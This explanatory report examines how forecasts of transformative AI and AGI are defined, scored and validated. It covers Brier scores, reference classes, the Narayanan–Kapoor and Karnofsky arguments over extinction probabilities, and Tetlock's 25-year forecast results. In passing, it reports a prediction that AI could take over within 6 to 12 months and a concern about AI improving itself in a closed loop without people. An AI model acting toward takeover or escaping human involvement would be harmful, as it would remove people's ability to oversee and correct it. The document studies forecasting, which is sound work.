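# Why claims about transformative AI are hard to validate, and how intuitions about it are tested

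## What is being claimed, and how is a forecast scored?

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Governments, AI companies and charitable foundations make plans that depend on when it will arrive and what it will do, so they need forecasts. These forecasts are hard to validate. A meteorologist who gives a 70% chance of rain can compare thousands of past forecasts with the weather that followed, but transformative AI would arrive only once, if at all, and many forecasters place it decades ahead. Researchers therefore use indirect tests: how the same forecasters did on earlier questions, how well they predict the next year or two of AI, how other technologies developed, and whether quantitative models of AI progress fit new data. All of these tests require a clear statement of the claim, and most require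 a way to score it.

Claims about transformative AI are of three kinds, which people often confuse. One kind concerns timing, and a forecast of when some level of AI will arrive is called a timeline. For example, in November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

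Other claims concern what AI will do to the economy and to science. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and experienced forecasters what would follow if AI surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the experts expected the US economy to grow by around 4% a year. They also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall to AI.

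Other claims are about catastrophe. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at about 5%. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave it at least 10%.

Evidence for one kind of claim need not support another. Two economists can agree on how fast AI will improve and still expect very different economic effects. Karger and colleagues found that most of their respondents' disagreement about the long-run economy came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less came from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

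### Transformative AI, AGI and HLMI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, roughly defined "transformative AI" for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that left much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which a system could satisfy in any of three ways. It could be able to do, unaided, all the work human scientists would do to develop a technology that then drives such a transition. It could be able to perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of world wages. Or it could be a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition directly. The definition depends on an AI's effects, so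 an AI that lacks many human abilities could still qualify if it transformed a few important fields.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Business consultants were already calling AI transformative, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the effects they meant fell far short of an industrial revolution. The historical comparison is also imprecise. The world economy grew by a much larger factor between 1940 and 2020 than between 1760 and 1840, so someone could argue that computers already meet the definition. Some forecasters use a number instead, most often a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting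 and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, roughly as AI that performs most cognitive work at least as well as people do. There is no agreed definition, so a forecast date for AGI means little unless one knows which definition it uses. Panellists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) had to imagine a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Sarma and colleagues describe a different approach by Hendrycks and others, who score AI systems on ten cognitive abilities taken from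 the psychology of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

Surveys that ask when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive define it differently. Grace and colleagues defined it as existing once machines, without human help, could do every task better than people and at lower cost. They asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* limited HLMI to AI better than humans at every *cognitive* task, and the median answer was 2030. An earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom asked only for AI that could carry out most professions as well as a typical human. The 2047 and 2030 forecasts also came from different people at different times, so the definitions don't explain the whole gap. But definitions can matter a great deal. In the survey by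 Grace and colleagues, the median date for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the one for HLMI.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when society measurably changes. AGI and HLMI refer to the first stage, and transformative AI, as Karnofsky roughly defined it, refers to the last. The gap can be long; American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. AI may spread faster because companies can deliver software instantly over the internet. Still, an AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

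### What makes a forecast scorable

People who disagree about AI can score a forecast only if they can agree afterwards on whether the event happened. The forecast needs a precisely defined event, a date, a probability and an agreed source for checking the outcome.

Karnofsky's own 2016 forecast has some of these. He put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. The deadline, May 2036, is clear enough. The probability is only a lower bound, so someone who believed 10% and someone who believed 60% could both endorse it. The event is the one defined in detail above, but Karnofsky himself called that definition "far from precise", and he named no one to decide whether the event had happened. He acknowledged that the claim was extremely difficult to evaluate.

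In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a question that specified an event, a date and a source: what is the longest task time horizon, at 80% success, that any AI will reach by the end of the year? A task time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figures are published by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff pay professionals to attempt a set of mostly software tasks and record how long they take. For each AI, they then fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

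The survey also gave probabilities, though indirectly. A forecaster whose median answer is 3.4 hours thinks there is a 50% chance that the true figure will be higher. The median answer was 3.4 hours among the experts and 3.5 hours among the superforecasters, people who ranked near the top in earlier forecasting tournaments (mostly on geopolitical questions a few months ahead). The longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth that the panel expected by December had already happened.

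The time horizon is precise, but it does not directly measure what people wanted to know. METR stresses that a time horizon of eight hours would not mean that AI could do anyone's job for a day, because METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria and are mostly in software. Tenfold increases in the time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, for AI, tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take them thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR also considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were reporting that abilities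 relevant to AI research had become harder to measure even as they grew.

No measurement exists for AGI, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its own panellists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and, assuming that the panel does agree, a median year of 2050. This forecast can be scored by counting votes, but it predicts the panel's judgement rather than the technology itself. If the panel were slow to recognise AGI, or quick to declare it, a forecaster who was right about the technology could still be scored as wrong. Forecasting platforms that write their own criteria for AGI face a related problem. Sarma and colleagues think that such criteria usually describe something narrower and easier than AGI as most people understand it, which would make the platforms' dates too early for the broader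 concept.

A forecast may also be conditional. The experts' prediction of 4% growth applies only if AI progresses rapidly by 2030. If progress is slower, nobody will be able to score that prediction, however carefully Karger and colleagues worded it.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Suppose a tournament has ten yes-or-no questions about whether events will happen, and five of the events do. Ana gives every event a 50% chance. Ben gives five events an 80% chance, and four of them happen. He gives the other five a 20% chance, and one of them happens.

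Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose one forecaster, Ana, gives every event a 50% chance, and half of them happen. Another, Ben, gives some events 80% and the rest 20%, and these happen 80% and 20% of the time, respectively. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts would help someone decide which events to prepare for. Ana's forecasts lack discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not.

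The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. Ana's gap is 0.5 on every question, so she scores 0.25. Ben has eight gaps of 0.2, which contribute 0.04 each, and two gaps of 0.8, which contribute 0.64 each. The total is 1.60, and dividing it by the ten questions gives him a score of 0.16.

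Carla sorts the questions exactly as Ben does but says 100% and 0%. Eight of her gaps are 0 and two are 1, so her score is 0.20. Her discrimination is as good as Ben's, and the 0.04 difference between their scores is the penalty for her overconfidence. Events she called certain happened only 80% of the time, and 0.2 squared is 0.04. She still beats Ana, so a badly calibrated forecaster can be more useful than a perfectly calibrated one. When a group of forecasters advertises only its calibration, readers therefore can't tell how useful its forecasts are.

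The score also depends on the questions. If only one of the ten events had happened, a person who said 10% every time would have scored 0.09, much better than Ben, despite showing no discrimination. Brier scores allow a fair comparison only between people who answered the same questions.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is $q$ and states $p$ has an expected penalty of $q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$, which is smallest when $p$ equals $q$. For example, a forecaster who believes 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

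### Base rates and intuitions

To estimate a probability, forecasters often start by choosing a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, and finding how often the event occurred among them, called the base rate. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives the example of a founder who says that her startup will be the next Google. There have been perhaps millions of startups, and hardly any became anything like Google, so she needs strong evidence that hers is different.

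Estimates of how likely transformative AI is depend heavily on the choice of reference class. Two candidates are economic growth and the history of AI research, and neither is plainly the right one. Someone who looks at the last two centuries of economic growth, a few percent a year throughout, will find a sudden acceleration very unlikely. Most of the economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues stayed close to recent trends and cited historical base rates among their reasons. Someone who looks at the history of AI research gets a different answer. Analysts at Open Philanthropy estimated the chance of AGI using only how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. Counting from 1956, the attempt was only about 65 years old, so the next few decades would add a large amount of effort relative to what came before.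 Their best guess was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%. Karnofsky, who also considered evidence about AI itself, put the chance of transformative AI by the same year at more than 10%.

Many people hear that transformative AI may come this century and, without choosing a reference class, feel that the idea is too wild to be likely. Karnofsky, who says he first reacted the same way, suspects that some reference class usually lies behind the feeling, and that naming it gives both sides something to argue about. Often part of the feeling remains that nobody can spell out. An intuition, in this sense, is a judgement about AI's future that its holder cannot fully derive from stated premises. People who expect transformative AI early have intuitions as much as sceptics do. Karnofsky's 10% estimate in 2016 drew on many undocumented conversations, and he did not expect the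 written argument to convince many readers. But a Brier score requires only a probability and an outcome, so someone who cannot explain an intuition can still publish it as a probability with a date and have it scored.

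## Why are claims about AI decades ahead hard to check?

A Brier score for one forecast is weak evidence of the forecaster's judgement, and a claim about AI in 2060 can't be scored for decades. Sarma and colleagues devote a chapter of their RAND review to this problem. AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. Better-worded questions would remove some obstacles, but not the most basic one, that the event happens at most once.

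### One event gives little evidence

Sceptics about transformative AI gain little credit when it fails to arrive, even if they were right. Suppose Dana gives it a 10% chance of arriving by 2050 and Femi gives it 50%. If it arrives by then, Femi gave that outcome five times the probability Dana did, so the evidence favours his view by 5 to 1. If it does not, Dana gave that outcome 90% and Femi gave it 50%, so the evidence favours her view by only 1.8 to 1. An observer who had trusted them equally would put about 83% on Femi's view if it arrived, but only about 64% on Dana's if it did not.

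The ratios multiply when there are more questions. If Dana and Femi had given those same probabilities to four independent events, and none had happened, the evidence would favour Dana by about 10 to 1. But transformative AI is one event, so it provides only one ratio.

Low probabilities need far more data. Suppose a forecaster has called many events 5% likely, and a sceptic suspects that such events really happen 10% of the time. In 20 questions one would expect one event if the forecaster is right and two if the sceptic is, a difference that luck could easily produce. The standard formula for testing a proportion, which NIST's *Sample sizes required* derives, gives the number needed:

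$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95} + 0.84\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90}}{0.10 - 0.05}\right)^2 \approx 185$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% (the significance level) when the forecaster is right, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the power) of catching the error when the sceptic is right. The 185 questions must also be independent. Ten questions about one AI model's test scores provide much less evidence than ten independent questions, because one surprisingly good model would settle all ten at once.

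### Feedback comes too late

A weather forecaster who is overconfident on Monday can find out on Tuesday and adjust, but someone who forecasts AI in 2060 may retire before learning anything from the result. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the combined answers gave a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116, when few if any of the respondents will be alive. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2164. The date moved by 48 years without any outcome to show which answer was better.

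Late feedback also weakens incentives. Sarma and colleagues note that people who bet on a distant event cannot use the money they staked until the question resolves. Few people trade in such markets, so a rich participant can shift the price cheaply.

A young field could compensate by having rival teams check each other's work, as weather forecasters and economic modellers do. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI forecasting has few independent models, and researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential ones. People in the field have known about the problem for years. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues asked experts in economics and forecasting which research questions mattered most. One of their highest priorities was how to validate forecasts that have not yet fully resolved.

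### The target is vague, and it moves

Chess shows how much a good measure of progress helps. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe how Russell and Norvig, in their 1995 AI textbook, extended the trend in the best chess programs' ratings since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess players had long agreed on a rating system, and a match could test the prediction. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found no comparable measure of progress toward HLMI.

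Even careful readers confuse the milestones that survey respondents were asked about. Sarma and colleagues define HLMI in one place as machines that outperform people at every task, and in another as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human. They also say full automation of labour requires economic deployment, but the survey question was when all occupations would be *automatable*, whether or not anyone had automated them. HLMI and full automation were two ways of asking when machines could outperform people at everything, so the 69-year gap between the answers makes it unclear what belief the survey measured.

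AI researchers have built many tests, but the tests become less useful over time. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and so many later models scored in the high 80s that the exam could barely distinguish between them. Some of the improvement may have come from models seeing the questions in training. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option 57% of the time. The people who run a test may also not be independent. OpenAI funded the mathematics test FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, which the public learned only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

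A precise question can also tell us little about what matters. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people gave a combined 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) agreed with the 96%, but thought the definition was too watered down for the answer to mean much for policy.

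Some researchers doubt that AGI is a single target, because AI can be expert at programming and still fail at simple physical reasoning. Sarma and colleagues reply that defining AGI as AI that performs every task at the level of a human expert makes sense however uneven AI's abilities are. The unevenness does make progress hard to judge, since an AI that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or far from it, depending on the other 20%.

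### No agreed reference class

Forecasters disagree about which past cases are relevant to transformative AI, so they have no shared frequency to check their forecasts against. When they disagree about an election, they can at least look at the same past elections. Other political forecasts partly share AI's problem. Before 2015 no country had left the eurozone, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, suggested that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. But each of those classes contains real cases that closely resemble a Greek exit. The classes that people propose for transformative AI, such as past economic revolutions, contain fewer cases, and those cases are much less similar to it.

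### Forecasts can change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast that AGI is near may help bring about what it predicts, by attracting money and talent to AI companies. Moore's law is a well-documented example of a forecast influencing its own outcome. In the 1960s Gordon Moore noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was following a regular curve, and the computer industry's trade association later adopted the curve in its official planning. Companies then knew how fast they had to improve to keep up with competitors. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". So the success of Moore's law is weaker evidence that people can foresee technology than it first appears.

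A warning can prevent the event it predicts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause in development. If governments imposed a pause and no takeover followed, nobody could rerun the year without the pause to find out whether the forecast had been wrong or the pause had prevented a takeover.

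Forecasters can partly avoid this by stating what they expect under each policy. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts because they are also more useful. A government cannot tell from a forecast of a 20% chance of disaster whether any particular action would reduce it. But only one policy gets tried, so the forecasts for the others remain unscored.

### Skill on short questions may not carry over

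No one has a track record of forecasting AGI, and a good record on other questions is a reason to trust someone's AGI forecasts only if the skill is the same. Forecasters can do well on many short-range questions by following the news closely and expecting little to change, but over thirty years that expectation could be the main source of error. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone can be well calibrated on whether AI will pass a given test next year but badly calibrated on when AI will match human intelligence.

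Expertise in AI is not an obvious substitute for checking these claims. Sarma and colleagues cite Armstrong and Sotala, who analysed 95 predictions about AI timelines and found the experts' predictions "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". So far there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the technology, relative to practised forecasters on a question about AGI.

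### The case against using extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from these difficulties that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification that does not rest on controversial beliefs they could reasonably reject. A forecaster must therefore be able to persuade a sceptic that a probability is sound, and Narayanan and Kapoor think there are only three ways to do so: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or an appeal to the forecaster's own judgement.

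Car insurers can estimate risk by induction because they have records of many similar drivers. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction by AI from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused are no better a guide. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe present AI, not the future AI that people worry about.

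Deduction can work even for an event that nobody has seen. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often a very large asteroid will hit. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable theory for AI. Some models estimate how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but these models rely on much less certain assumptions and do not address loss of control.

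Forecasts of AI decades ahead therefore rest on judgement, and judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds. The median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on the published graph. Few people changed their minds, even though participants were paid for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found hardly any quantitative models and mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

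Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that track records could not show whom to trust. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G does too, but never gives a probability below 1%, even to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecasters answer different sets of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many questions it would take to be 95% sure that F will have the better average score.

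Their answers differ on only 1% of questions, where the average difference in Brier score is on the order of $0.01^2$. Across all questions, the average difference is on the order of $0.01^3$, or one in a million. Luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.3. Averaging over $N$ questions divides that by $\sqrt{N}$, so $N$ must be around a trillion before the difference can be distinguished from luck. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily, $N$ must be around a hundred million. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the exaggeration of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

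That is too strong, because the numbers are so large only when the evaluator averages over all the questions, nearly all of which are irrelevant to the difference. An evaluator could look only at the events that G called 1%. In the thought experiment these happen 0.5% of the time on average, and by the formula used above, it takes about 2,600 of them to tell 0.5% from 1%. If the true chance were one in a million, 300 would be enough, because 300 events with a real 1% chance would all fail to happen only about 5% of the time. So an evaluator can catch a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks, given a few hundred or a few thousand resolved questions about rare events. For AI extinction, there is no set of rare events similar enough for the result to carry over. This lack of a reference class, rather than any special property of small probabilities, still supports Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion.

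Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates of extinction risk to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic scoring rule may add to the bias, because it gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this pushes an unsure forecaster toward the top of their range, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the rule rewards stating the average of the range. Someone torn equally between 1% and one in a million should say about 0.5%. They should use the same number in a cost-benefit analysis, so it's hard to see it as a distortion.

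Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set these aside. They say the burden of evidence falls on the people who use high estimates to argue for restrictions. A reader objected in the comments that uncertainty can support either side. The essay also asserts that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is unclear how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident about a policy's effect on it.

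### Who has the burden of proof?

Karnofsky had considered a similar question in 2021. He defended forecasts of transformative AI, not of extinction, so his argument only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. He estimated about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. To see how much evidence such claims need, he looked for the probabilities someone might start from before studying AI in detail.

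A bolder claim, that this is the most important century in history, has the least favourable starting point. Karnofsky gave it a 15–30% chance. If humanity's past and future together contain 1,000 to 100,000 centuries, an average one has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation could last billions of years, the chance falls below one in ten million. Karnofsky replied that this century is not average, because civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and humanity is very near the beginning of any such long future. This gave him a starting probability of about 1 in 1,000, and he accepted that other evidence would have to raise it roughly a hundredfold. He then gave other reasons to think this century is unusual, including that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

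The estimate based only on the length and effort of AI research starts much higher, at 13% for AGI by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky called these figures not much lower than his own. But moving from 13% to 50%, or from 20% to two thirds, takes evidence that favours the claim by about 7 or 8 to 1, which is more than Femi would gain over Dana if transformative AI actually arrived. That is a lot of evidence, but detailed facts about AI could plausibly supply it.

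A sudden acceleration in economic growth looks less unlikely in light of thousands of years of history than in light of the last two centuries, because growth has mostly sped up over the long run. One model that Karnofsky cites extends the longer trend and projects explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He gives this projection limited weight, partly because the model does not fully account for a change as sudden as the industrial revolution.

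His most general point is that some people, at some time, will presumably live through the most important century, and a rule that rejects any extraordinary claim that lacks overwhelming evidence would lead them to the wrong answer.

Karnofsky argues persuasively that a very low probability needs as much defence as a high one. The lack of a reference class is a reason to doubt both, and a government that leaves AI unregulated because it considers extinction far-fetched is also relying on a guess. But he does not supply what Narayanan and Kapoor asked for, because his starting points range too widely to persuade a sceptic of any particular number, and they concern the arrival and importance of AI, not the chance that it kills everyone. The two sides also have different decisions in mind. Karnofsky was asking whether the forecasts deserve to be taken seriously, and he helped to run a foundation,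 which can spend its money on a hunch. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to private organisations using such forecasts, only to governments using them to coerce people.

### Planning without a trusted probability

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can act without first agreeing on a forecast. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely or disagree about the odds. Governments could similarly treat AGI forecasts as scenarios, and ask which ones are plausible, would matter greatly and lack adequate preparation. They would begin with measures that are useful in almost any future, such as hiring technical experts and learning to test AI models. They would also decide in advance which developments should make them reconsider their plans, such as AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or AI that does more than half of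 AI research.

This is much like Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that do more good than harm even if the risk turns out to be negligible. For inexpensive measures, the two positions are nearly the same, so the dispute over probabilities hardly matters.

The probability of a catastrophe matters when a precaution has large downsides. A long pause in AI development might be justified if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, but a serious mistake if it is one in a million. Planners can't tell which from a list of scenarios alone. Even calling a scenario "plausible" requires a rough estimate of its probability; otherwise planners would have to prepare for an alien invasion too. Sarma and colleagues recognise part of the problem, warning that planners who point to extreme risks can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. They also admit that if AGI arrives within one to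 four years, as some company leaders expect, much of the preparation they propose may come too late.

### Where the critics stood in November 2026

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, and rejected the picture of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. On 10 November 2026, they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called advanced AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still expected people and organisations to adapt slowly, and thought this would set the pace of social change more than the technology would. They wanted a wide range of defences against AI risks, with much more effort on making society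 resilient.

Kapoor and colleagues also took seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. Many forecasts of explosive progress depend on it. They planned to test it with long, open-ended research tasks, because AI has improved fastest on tasks whose results are easy to verify. In their first trial, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers written by AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues intend to repeat the trial as models improve, which would regularly test their own view.

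In a separate online note, Narayanan predicted that even fully automating the *tasks* in most cognitive jobs would not cause a sudden break, because people would still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He was more worried about AI improving itself in a closed loop without people, and argued that regulators should target that process rather than superintelligence or thresholds of computing power. Such a rule would restrict some AI development, but regulators could apply it by looking at how a company does its research, without first agreeing on the probability of extinction.

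## How accurate are forecasts ten or more years ahead in other fields?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AI in 2060, but researchers can now check the many forecasts of the year 2000 that people made in the 1960s. If such forecasts nearly always failed, that would be a reason to distrust AI timelines, however good the arguments for them seemed. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence for his employer, Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how much it could rely on forecasts ten or more years ahead. He reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it was difficult to learn much of value from past attempts.

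### Why old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser gave seven reasons why it is hard to learn how accurate old long-range forecasts were. Many are too vague to score. In 1964 someone predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it is unclear whether a chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997 counts. A 1980 prediction that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 is precise enough to check against population estimates. But even for a precise forecast, the data may be missing. To check a prediction that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, researchers found figures only for other years and had to guess.

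Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Words are a poor substitute for numbers because people can read them in different ways. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against.

There is usually no baseline either, such as a poll of educated people from the same year, so a forecaster who was often right may have chosen easy questions. Most forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody planned to check. Few studies were designed to show why some forecasts did better than others. The questions in even a well-designed study may be too different from the ones that matter now.

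Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study of more than 400 long-range forecasts, Mullins (2018), but advised against drawing major conclusions from it. Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, and counted it as correct if the error was no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A 20-year forecast could be off by six years and still count as correct. This method gave odd results for forecasts about what would be true in a given year. In 1975 someone predicted which antennas three deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. Mullins marked the prediction wrong by 13 years, because the stations had already had those antennas in 1972. Another forecaster predicted that fusion power would *not* be a significant source of energy in 2000, which has no date of first occurrence. Muehlhauser thought other researchers might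 usefully regrade the forecasts.

### Does accuracy fall to chance after five years?

Muehlhauser looked up the scores from Philip Tetlock's study of experts' political and economic forecasts, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), and found that accuracy declined at longer range much less than he had expected. The study is the source of the common claim that expert predictions are no better than chance beyond five years, and Tetlock himself later wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out".

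On questions one or two years ahead, the experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average. On longer-term questions, mostly three to five years ahead, the gap was about 16 points. Their ability to distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't fell a little more. Their forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes at short range and about 13% at longer range, compared with zero for chance. Accuracy therefore fell only slightly at longer range, but it was unimpressive at both ranges, and people forecasting outside their own field did about as well.

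These data provide almost no evidence about accuracy over longer periods, because only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due by 2005. Tetlock's later tournaments mostly asked about events within six months. Superforecasters in those tournaments had roughly the same accuracy about a year before a question closed as they did four months before. Muehlhauser thought this was compatible with accuracy declining slowly over longer periods, but it can't establish that it does.

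### Tetlock's 25-year forecasts

Tetlock had also asked some people for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, and by 2022 he could score them. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compared specialists with well-educated generalists. Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988, including four specialists in the spread of nuclear weapons. Another 34 made forecasts in 1997, including 11 nuclear specialists and nine specialists in border disputes and secession.

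Each forecaster estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would declare that it had nuclear weapons, and back this up with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues chose these topics to give the forecasters a fair chance of success, because such changes are slow and uncommon but do happen. Of these countries, India and Pakistan declared themselves nuclear powers in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Nine of the 40 border changes happened.

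The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate rows show scores for an imaginary forecaster who gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which a change happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so this is a demanding standard.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
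| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The specialists clearly beat the generalists on nuclear weapons. In their 25-year forecasts, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to countries that did not. The generalists gave 52% and 13%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

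Border specialists had no such advantage. In forecasts 25 years ahead, they gave a 37% probability to the border changes that happened, while generalists gave 41%. Both groups gave 14% to the changes that did not happen. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than anyone understands why states break up.

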